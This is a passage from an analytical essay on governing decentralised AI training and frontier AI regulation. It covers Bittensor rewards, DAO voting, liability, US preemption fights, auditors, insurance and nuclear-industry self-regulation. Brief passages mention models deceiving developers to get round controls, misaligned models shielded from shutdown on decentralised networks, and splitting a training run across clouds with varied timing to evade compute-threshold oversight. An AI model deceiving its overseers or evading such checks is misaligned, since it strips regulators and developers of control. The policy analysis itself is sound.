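Contributors do have one kind of influence, because they can leave. When fewer people than expected took part in the Covenant-72B run, the team had to lengthen its training schedule. In principle, people could withhold their machines from a model they thought dangerous or dishonest, which would give its organisers an incentive to explain and justify their plans. This would work only if contributors cared about more than payment and the organisers couldn't replace them. The Covenant team kept spare participants on hand so that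 it could quickly replace anyone who dropped out.

### What the tokens reward

Contributors to Covenant-72B were paid through Bittensor, the best-known network that pays for AI work with a digital token. Bittensor, whose token is called TAO, runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. In March 2026 the network had 128 subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating images or training language models. Maymin (2026), who co-owns a project on the network, describes how subnets work in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*. Participants called miners do the task, and validators score their work. Of every 100 new tokens that a subnet receives, 41 go to the miners, 41 to the validators and 18 to the subnet's owner.

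Validators might be tempted to give their friends high scores, so the network compares their scores and gives more weight to validators with more stake, meaning tokens that they or their backers have committed. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake and give a miner 2, 8 and 9 out of 10. The stake-weighted median is 2, so the network cuts the two higher scores to 2. Validators also earn more if their scores stay close to the median. Cheats with little stake therefore gain little, but a validator with most of the stake can decide every score.

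Some other blockchains punish cheats by taking their deposits. On Ethereum, a validator that signs two conflicting versions of the record loses part of its stake. A deposit deters cheating if its size multiplied by the chance of proof exceeds the gain from cheating. If cheating earns $2,000 and the deposit is $10,000, the chance of proof must be above 20%. The chance is high for conflicting records because software can prove that somebody signed both. But software can't prove that a chatbot gave a married couple flattering advice, and no deposit is large enough if the chance of proof is close to zero.

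The rewards mostly measure performance. In the Covenant-72B run, the validator measured how much a contribution improved the model's predictions on a sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that contributor with the improvement on unassigned text. A contribution that helped more with the unassigned text received a negative score, since its sender had probably copied somebody else's work. This guards against participants who want payment without doing the training. It doesn't test whether the finished model is honest, since a model also needs to predict text well to deceive people.

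A subnet could make honesty its task, but its validators would earn the most by agreeing with whoever held the most stake. A validator who gave flattery a low score would therefore lose money if the others liked it. The division of rewards between subnets has even less to do with alignment. Since November 2025, it has depended on how much money flows into each subnet, which reflects what investors expect to be profitable.

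Even performance has had only a modest effect on pay. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed nearly two years of records up to February 2025, just before a major change to the network's rules. Both work for FLock.io, which also develops decentralised AI. Within subnets, the correlation between miners' rewards and their performance scores was typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The correlation between rewards and stake was between 0.5 and 0.8, and it was higher still for validators. Some of that correlation may arise because miners who earn a lot can add their earnings to their stake. But stake was almost unrelated to miners' performance, so success at the task doesn't explain much of the link between stake and rewards.

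### Do the networks stay decentralised?

Some advocates want to use tokens for voting as well as for payment. Programs on a blockchain control the rules and funds of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), and its members vote on changes. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, argue that DAOs could align AI with a wider range of people. They contrast DAOs with Google, where about 4,000 employees persuaded the company to give up a military contract in 2018 but had no vote, so managers could later go back on the decision. In a DAO, such a decision would bind the organisation until another vote reversed it. The three worked at Algovera, which funded the paper and uses a blockchain to fund AI projects.

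Whether token voting spreads control depends on who holds the votes. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) explain in *Slaying the Dragon* that most decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) give one vote to each token, and that they have concentrated ownership and low turnout. In 2022, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power across several major DAOs. Low turnout strengthens large holders further. If the owners of only 10% of the tokens vote, someone with just over 5% of all tokens can win any vote.

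Anyone can also buy votes, and the people an AI system harms may own none. A bank customer whom a model wrongly refuses a loan has no say in the DAO that governs it unless she buys tokens, while an investor who never uses the model can have thousands of votes. The investor mainly wants the token's price to rise, which gives the DAO a reason to please paying users. Like the pressure shareholders put on a company, this incentive doesn't account for harm to people who don't pay for the model.

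Stake in Bittensor was also highly concentrated. Lui and Sun found that the richest 1% of wallets (accounts on the blockchain) held 90% of the stake in the median subnet. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, so their owners could control the scores. Concentration was lower in older and larger subnets, which suggests that it may fall as a network matures. However, the number of wallets may differ from the number of people in control, because one person may own many wallets and a validator's stake may belong to many backers who can move it elsewhere.

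Lui and Sun propose capping how much of a wallet's stake counts. The cap would raise the number of wallets needed for a majority, but a rich owner could split their stake between several wallets, which Clifton and colleagues note is easy on an anonymous network.

Bitcoin shows how control can concentrate in a decentralised system and how participants can resist it. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. A small miner working alone could wait years for a reward, so most join pools, which share the income and usually let the operator choose what goes into a block. In June 2014 one pool, GHash.io, briefly had more than half of the network's computing power, enough to reverse recent payments. Some miners left, and the operator promised to stay below 40%. Mining remained concentrated, and in 2025 the two largest pools together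 added around half of new blocks. But the threat of exit restrained GHash.io because every miner could see the pool's share and switch to another in minutes, whereas people who use AI can rarely see a fault in alignment so clearly.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, had called the network "decentralization theatre". Three people jointly hold the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor, and Dare claimed that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled this group. He also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets and selling tokens to pressure the company.

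Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his tokens in the subnets, worth less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and said this affected payments as anyone's sale would. He did not answer the claim about the upgrade keys. The dispute is unresolved, but even if Steeves's account is correct, a sufficiently rich investor can cut a team's income without any special privilege, because payments follow investment.

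The departure hurt those who stayed, as TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours. Within a day, Steeves proposed linking ownership of a subnet to how long its team commits its tokens, so that investors would have warning before a team left. This would protect investors but would not change who holds the keys.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

Courts can give developers a reason to be careful about harm to people who are not their customers, but only if there is somebody to sue. The more widely control is spread, the harder it becomes to find that person:

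| | Who could be sued | Who could be ordered to stop | Who could repair a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model run by its developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for all users at once |
| Open-weight model | The developer, or whoever changed or ran the copy | Each person running a copy | The developer or anyone else, but each user must install the repair |
| Network that nobody coordinates | Any participants whom a court can identify | Each participant separately | Participants, if enough of them agree |

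Courts can sometimes hold a DAO liable. In 2023 an American federal court ordered Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website, after nobody appeared in court to defend it. But collecting money from an anonymous group is harder than winning a judgment against it, and the threat of a judgment may not influence members who believe they can't be found.

Kryś and colleagues worry most about networks in which the machines coordinate themselves, because there is no obvious place to switch a dangerous model off. Fair Observer treats this as an advantage, because a government can seize a data centre but not millions of laptops. The same property that would protect a model from a dictator who wanted to suppress it would also protect a misaligned model from everybody else. Clifton and colleagues describe a DAO with no human members, in which an AI system sells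 its work and spends the income on more computing power.

No such network for training large models existed when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and Covenant-72B was not trained on one either. A court that wanted to stop its training run could have sent an order to Covenant AI or Cloudflare. The features that made the run less decentralised than its builders claimed also made it easier to hold someone responsible.

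The same techniques can help a single company avoid oversight. Suppose a law applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could split a run of that size between ten cloud providers, each of which would see only a tenth of it. The providers might detect the scheme by comparing their records of network traffic. But machines that exchange data only every half hour or so leave a faint pattern, and the company could disguise it further by varying the timing.

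### The builders' reply

Most of these criticisms concern attempts to rival frontier models, and people who build smaller systems can reasonably say they have a different aim. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, the Decentralization Research Center argues that AI development need not end in concentration. A city library or a patients' cooperative, for example, could adapt an open-weight model for its own members. Such an organisation would have an address, a budget and a legal identity, so people could sue it or ask it to fix a fault. Its members would also use the system and suffer from its mistakes, so it would have a more direct incentive to serve them than a distant company has.

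Models well behind the frontier are also less likely to cause a catastrophe. Kryś and colleagues accept that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI lags far enough behind and defences improve in the meantime.

This is a good defence of small systems, but the center's evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the answer. It interviewed people who build and study the alternatives, and builders wrote its three case studies. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* raises the harder question of who speaks for a community. The people who turn up to meetings about an AI system are often activists and professionals, so an organised minority can take over a cooperative much as a rich investor can take over a DAO. Somebody also has to pay for the computers, agree on technical standards and settle disputes between communities, and each of these tasks tends to bring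 back a central body.

Small systems also need a good model to start from, and at present they mostly adapt ones that large companies have released openly. That supply could shrink, as Alibaba's closed releases show. If it does, decentralised training might be more useful as a fallback than as a competitor to frontier models. Epoch AI expects it to produce larger open models that trail the best ones, but in early 2026 anyone relying on it would have had a model about as good as one from 2023.

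## Should one authority write the rules, or many?

Courts and regulators can hold an AI developer to account only under rules that somebody has written. In the United States, several states have written rules for frontier developers, and Congress may replace them. The European Union has put the most capable models under one central authority. The choice between one authority and many matters for alignment because lawmakers who consider only part of the harm an AI system does will give its developer too little reason to prevent the rest.

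### Local wishes and distant victims

The economist Wallace Oates described the basic trade-off in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). Local governments can fit rules to local wishes more easily than a central government can, but a central government can take account of externalities that cross local borders.

Suppose two states decide how much safety testing to demand from AI developers. If a state chooses strictness x, the net gain from its rule is

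b·x − x²/2

where b·x is the benefit and x²/2 is the cost, which rises faster as the rule gets stricter. In one state b is 2, because few people there use AI, and in the other b is 6. The gain is largest when x equals b, so the ideal rules are 2 and 6, and together they are worth 2 + 18 = 20 units.

If a rule is m away from a state's ideal, that state loses m²/2. A national rule of 4 is too strict by 2 in one state and too lax by 2 in the other, so each state loses 2 units, for a total of 4.

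Now suppose that a share s of the benefit goes to people outside the state, who have no vote there. Each state then chooses a strictness of (1 − s)b, which falls short of the ideal by sb. Separate rules lose

(2s)²/2 + (6s)²/2 = 20s²

This is more than 4 once s exceeds √0.2, or about 0.45. Separate rules do better below that point because they fit local wishes, while the national rule does better above it because each state ignores too many of the people it protects.

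The comparison changes if a developer trains one model for the whole country and tests it to the stricter state's standard. Both states then get the same product, whatever the more relaxed state wanted. The table gives the loss compared with the ideal.

| Share of benefit outside the state (s) | Separate rules, separate products | Separate rules, one product | National rule of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
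| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 4 |

If companies sell the same product in both states, separate rules never do better than the national rule, because 4 is the best level that both states can share. Fitting rules to each state therefore helps mainly with things that companies can cheaply vary by state, such as how an employer may use a hiring tool.

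The national government also has to choose the right level. If it sets x away from 4 by e, the loss rises to 4 + e². A weak national rule of x = 1 loses 13 units, which is worse than separate rules for separate products unless s is above about 0.8. If the national government forbids state rules and puts nothing in their place, it sets x to zero and loses all 20 units, which in this model is never better than leaving the states alone.

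Nobody has measured s for AI, but it must differ greatly between harms. A biased hiring tool mostly hurts people who apply for jobs near their homes. If a tenth of the benefit of regulating it went to other states (s = 0.1), separate rules would lose only 0.2 units. The harm from a catastrophe would spread much further. About 12% of Americans live in California, so if the victims were spread evenly across the country, s would be about 0.88 for a Californian rule, and separate rules would lose 15.5 units. If the victims were spread evenly across the world, s would be about 0.96 even for a US federal rule.

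A state with a high s may still regulate AI. A catastrophe would do so much harm that California might want strict rules just to protect its own 39 million people. The model predicts only that its rules would be less strict than everybody else would want.

### Ostrom's case for many centres

People can sometimes control externalities without a single authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Farmers who shared a canal wrote their own rules, watched one another's gates and fined people who took water out of turn. They knew their river better than a distant ministry did. A village that tried a bad rule damaged its own harvest, and its neighbours could learn from the mistake.

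Ostrom and her colleagues had earlier compared police forces in American cities. Small and medium-sized forces generally did at least as well as large ones at patrols and emergency calls, but crime laboratories worked better when several forces shared them. She therefore argued for polycentric governance partly because it lets each task be done at the scale that suits it.

She also found that the long-lasting systems shared several features. Everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource, and the users had a say in the rules. The monitors were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, disputes were cheap to settle, and governments let the users organise. In large systems, small groups were nested inside bigger ones.

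Frontier AI has some of these features, since its few developers know one another and expect to deal with one another for years. But unlike a farmer, who can see a neighbour's open gate, a developer cannot see what a rival is training unless an outside evaluator gets in. The farmers who make the rules also suffer when the canal runs dry, while most of the people exposed to AI have no say in the developers' rules. Small penalties for a first offence suit offences that everyone can survive, so they are a poor defence when a single offence could cause a disaster.

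The conditions are easier to meet inside a company. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to firms that use autonomous AI agents. It treats the principles as "alignment operators", arrangements that change the payoffs so that people and AI agents do better by cooperating. A firm can log what its agents do and restrict one that breaks a rule, which is much harder between rival laboratories.

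Dividing rule-making among many authorities can also leave a gap. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a mapping of AI governance that found regulators concentrated on deployment, operation and monitoring. A state that regulates how hospitals use a model can do little about the training choices that made the model deceptive.

### One international body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares one international AI body with several, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements.

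A single body would have more authority. A government or a large company could not easily dismiss it as one forum among ten, and it could settle conflicts between rules on trade, security and human rights. Taking part would also cost less. A small country can send good negotiators to one set of meetings but probably not to a dozen, so a scattered system tends to favour countries with many diplomats.

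However, a single body could take years to set up and would be hard to change afterwards. Its founders would have to guess which AI problems would matter most, and the effects of a wrong guess could last for decades. If the body were captured or deadlocked, nobody else would have the authority to act. Strict obligations also deter countries from joining, while obligations that every country accepts may be too weak to matter.

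When several bodies make the rules, countries and companies can engage in forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them what they want. In the 1980s, for example, the United States was dissatisfied with the United Nations agency for intellectual property and moved its campaign for stricter protection into trade talks. An AI developer could likewise support whichever standards body required the least testing, which would reduce its incentive to test more. But forum shopping can also help reformers bypass a body that one country has blocked.

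The three researchers concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad one could be worse. That seems right for alignment. Governments could agree on a common way to report dangerous incidents without giving the body that oversees it power over school chatbots too. If that body turned out to be badly designed, they would lose less because it would control less.

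### The American fight over preemption

Preemption occurs when national law displaces state or local law on the same matter. The recent American dispute over preemption began with attempts to remove state AI rules before Congress had agreed on replacements. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

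President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his executive order of December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

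States have retreated under this pressure without losing in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Developers that expect rules to disappear have less reason to invest in meeting them early, so a long dispute can weaken incentives even in states whose laws survive.

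The industry's main complaint is that state laws contradict one another. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate between EPIC, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill. Matt Schruers of the CCIA, a trade association, said that some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. He also argued that small companies suffer most from such conflicts and may withdraw from some states.

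CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends mainly on CCIA's assumptions about growth and is a poor measure of the cost of complying with different state laws.

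Fiefia, a Republican, wants states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, much as Oates's reasoning suggests. He objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The leading bill in Congress makes a similar division. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to create a national standard and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to a press release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that states could no longer impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic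 risks. They could still regulate the businesses that deploy AI, protect minors and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

In November, after the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep stricter laws. In the two-state example, suppose s is 0.2 and developers can supply different products. A uniform national rule of 4 loses 4 units, but a floor of 4 loses only 2.7, because the second state would raise its own rule to 4.8. If the national rule is as weak as 1, making it a floor cuts the loss from 13 units to 0.8.

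If one model serves the whole country, a floor of 4 loses 4.6 units, slightly more than the uniform rule, because the strictest state's rule applies everywhere, which is what the industry objects to. A floor therefore protects people against a national rule that is too weak, but may not give companies the single standard they want.

None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since the bill went to two House committees in July, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless somebody reintroduces it. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

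### What each law makes a developer gain or lose

The laws differ less in what they ask for than in what happens to a developer that does it badly.

| Law or agreement | Position in December 2026 | Effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, for example for breaking its own published safety framework |
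| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A state statute, according to Rep. Trahan's office | Duties closely related to those in California and New York |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A recognised audit to show customers and courts, but no penalty for going without one |
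| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Central enforcement powers since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible loss of the European market |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Damage to its reputation if it breaks its word |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Would add fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and possible suspension of a model |

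California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has a January start date, gives them 72 hours to report (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Such laws make it harder for a company to abandon a safety promise quietly, but Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, as long as it published the change and followed the new version. The risk of being fined for breaking a framework also gives developers a reason to promise less.

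The FRONTIER Act would limit this tactic by requiring the frameworks to meet federal minimums. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced a model's risk of catastrophe enough that its expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

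That suspension would probably matter much more than the fines. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so a $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue. If all of that revenue came from one model, a 45-day provisional suspension would cost the company about $2.5 billion. The threat gives the developer a strong reason to prevent dangerous behaviour, but it also gives the Commerce Secretary considerable power over the company.

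The bill also covers misalignment directly. Developers would have to report a model that deceived them to get round the developer's controls, if this happened outside a planned test and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a company that searches hard for deception will find more of it than one that barely looks. If reports damage reputations, the careful company may look worse, so auditors would need to check how thoroughly each company had searched.

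Europe combines central and local enforcement. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses, such as hiring. This roughly follows Oates's division, because a fault in a model can affect every EU country at once. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so the fine can encourage real safety work as well as accurate publicity. However, a mistake by the AI Office can affect the whole EU, and a German regulator that thought the Commission too lenient could not simply set a stricter rule for the same model.

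The White House accord relies on the companies to police themselves. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, much as Ostrom's farmers made their own rules. But the accord sets no penalties and does not require the companies to publish audit results. Customers and employees would find it hard to reward the more careful companies if they couldn't compare those results.

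Audits could make safety research more productive, but in Gan's model, racing labs respond by speeding up, which cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. The accord's text suggests that its steps might later become law, which would make the promises binding but would not limit the companies' speed.

### Auditors that developers choose and pay

Governments can decentralise enforcement even if one authority writes the rules. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed firm of its choice. These firms can pay higher salaries than a government agency, and they have a commercial reason to invent quicker and cheaper ways to find faults.

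California's SB 813 is a voluntary and much weaker version of this idea. The bill, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405, signed on the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards of independence and integrity. A careful developer can use a good audit to prove its care to customers who cannot see it for themselves, and may win business from a hospital or bank that insists on an audit, but a careless developer can avoid being audited because the law doesn't require it.

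If audits were compulsory, developers could shop for lenient auditors. Suppose a model has ten faults and each costs $5 million to repair. A strict auditor would find eight of them and a lenient one three, for the same fee. The developer would save $25 million in repairs by choosing the lenient auditor. Auditors would soon learn that being strict loses them clients. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they competed for business from the banks that paid them.

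SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates but forbids the verifier to accept payment that depends on the assessment's result. This stops the developer from paying extra for a good report, but the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. Fiefia said that Utah lawmakers were trying to solve this conflict of interest, while Schruers argued that lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit should measure.

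An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), suggests a remedy. Ordinarily, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

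An AI regulator could assign auditors in the same way and still let several firms compete on methods. However, a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer is harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke. Random assignment would also be less useful if only two or three firms had the skill to inspect frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer choose its verifier, but would require licences and an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

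### Courts and insurers

Liability can change which auditor a developer wants. Suppose each fault in the earlier example costs $5 million to repair and has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of harm, an expected harm of $10 million. If courts make the developer pay for all the harm, it saves an expected $5 million by repairing a fault and should prefer the strict auditor. If victims can prove or collect only 30% of their losses, the developer expects to pay $3 million for an unrepaired fault, which is less than the repair would cost, so it prefers not to find the fault.

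This is a decentralised way to enforce alignment, because anyone who suffers harm may bring a case and no regulator has to foresee the harm. Ball's (2025) draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would reinforce this role for the common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. It would also create a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. The draft would therefore centralise legislation but leave many courts to work out what careful development requires.

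Under SB 813, a court may treat an audit as relevant to a case but not as conclusive. According to a bill summary in Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier draft might have protected certified developers from some liability. This would have given more developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient certificate more valuable. Developers have less reason to be audited under the final law, but those who are have a stronger incentive to make the audit a good one.

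Courts work less well for the largest harms. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and the developer has assets of $50 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. It would refuse to spend $1 billion to remove the flaw, even though the public would gain. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no court to hear the case.

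The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a misaligned system causes a smaller accident, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. If the same flaw also has a 25% chance of causing a smaller accident, extra damages of $6 billion would make up the missing $1.5 billion of expected loss. But courts would need to estimate both probabilities, and American judges usually limit punitive damages to a small multiple of the victim's actual loss. The method also fails if the first visible accident is the catastrophe.

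Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which could reward them for alignment work before anything went wrong. Suppose a developer has a 2% annual chance of causing $500 million of harm and could halve that chance by spending $3 million a year on alignment. A fair premium would fall from $10 million to $5 million, saving the developer more than the work costs. But if the insurer could not tell whether developers had done the work, it would charge careful and careless companies the same premium. Insurance would then weaken the incentive to align AI, because the insurer would pay for the accidents.

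Insurers therefore need good audits, and they have more reason than the developer to hire a strict auditor. They also need risks that do not all produce claims at once. Even if an insurer covers a hundred companies that use AI from ten developers, one flaw that those developers share could bankrupt it. An insurer can respond by capping its payments or excluding catastrophes, but then the insurance gives the developer no financial incentive to prevent them.

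## What do electricity, nuclear power and aviation show?

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to judge how well they work. Nuclear power, electricity and aviation have much longer records, and in all three a company's mistake can hurt people who never bought anything from it.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other utilities feared that a second accident anywhere could lead the government to close every nuclear plant in the country. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its directors later told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that by April and May many in the industry saw the need to help each other focus on safety.

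When an accident at one company could close a whole industry, each company can have a much larger stake in the others' safety than in its own. Suppose that fifty utilities each own a reactor worth $3 billion, that each reactor has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and that one accident would close all fifty. A utility that halves only its own risk saves an expected $1.4 million a year, whereas each saves about $72 million a year if all fifty halve their risk.

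If the safety work costs each utility $5 million a year, none will do it alone, but all would gain from an agreement to do it together. Each would gain even more by skipping the work while the other forty-nine did it, so the agreement needs a way to deal with shirkers.

The nuclear industry's *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (INPO) proposed common benchmarks, independent evaluations and the exchange of experience between plants. INPO's inspectors criticise each plant harshly but in private, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Chief executives must then attend a meeting about the results. INPO also shows them a ranking of the plants from best to worst in a closed session each year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The chairman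 of one large utility told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but knew less about two of his coal units.

Keeping INPO's findings private probably makes its inspectors more candid and utilities more willing to admit faults. But it also means people who live near a badly run plant can't use those findings to pressure its owner.

### Insurance and the regulator behind INPO

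Nuclear operators also share some of the cost of one another's accidents. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, describes the rules as of 2010, when a nuclear operating company had to buy $375 million of private liability insurance. If an accident cost more than that, the industry had to pay up to about $112 million for every reactor in the country. With 104 reactors, the maximum was about $11.6 billion, nearly all of it for reactors that had not had the accident. The federal government was responsible for any further costs.

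Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this pool led the industry to found INPO, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right about insurance, expulsion from INPO could close a plant. His claim about INPO's founding is less convincing, because the pool used to be much smaller. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the required insurance at about $660 million in total. Even if all of it had come from the pool, each of the roughly one hundred reactors would have owed less than $7 million.

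INPO also has the support of a federal regulator. The NRC can order an unsafe plant to shut down, and after Three Mile Island it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which proposes a similar system for AI. Claims Journal's article credits INPO's success to the chief executives and the private criticism, and plays down federal authority. But INPO has never operated without the NRC, so its record can't show how well peer pressure would work alone.

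### What the nuclear safety record can and cannot show

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and the country has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, according to an article quoted in SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

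This record is less reassuring about very rare disasters. If the true rate were one serious accident every 13 years across all American reactors, there would still be about a 5% chance of going 40 years without one.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that the reforms after Three Mile Island reduced the number of moderate accidents but did not remove the risk of enormous ones. It estimated a rate for 2015 of 0.002 to 0.003 events per plant per year, or one every three to five years for a hundred plants. These events differ greatly in size, and a few very large accidents can do more damage than all the others together. An AI industry that became good at preventing small failures might likewise remain exposed to a catastrophe.

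INPO may also come to cover less of the industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join. A company with no operating reactors has less to lose from an industry-wide shutdown than one with ten, although an accident could still end its plans.

### Did competition make reactors less safe?

When utilities founded INPO, they were mostly local monopolies, so they could share their best methods without losing customers. From the late 1990s, electricity reforms in some states led utilities to sell about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale markets. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

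Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept. She used difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. If fires fell by 30% at the reactors that were sold and by 10% at the others, the method would attribute the extra 20 percentage points to the sale. The 10% fall common to both groups might come from better technology or stricter national rules. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Hausman found that their safety records and trends were similar before the sales.

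The 2013 version of the study gives these estimates:

| Safety measure | Estimated effect of the sale |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and other unplanned power changes | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Escalated enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% |
| Radiation exposure of all workers combined | −25% |
| Average radiation exposure per worker | −18% |

The estimates for the first three measures are imprecise because such events are rare, but they rule out even moderate increases at the 5% significance level. The sold reactors also ran more of the time, which gave them more opportunities for accidents. When Hausman allowed for this, the improvements were larger.

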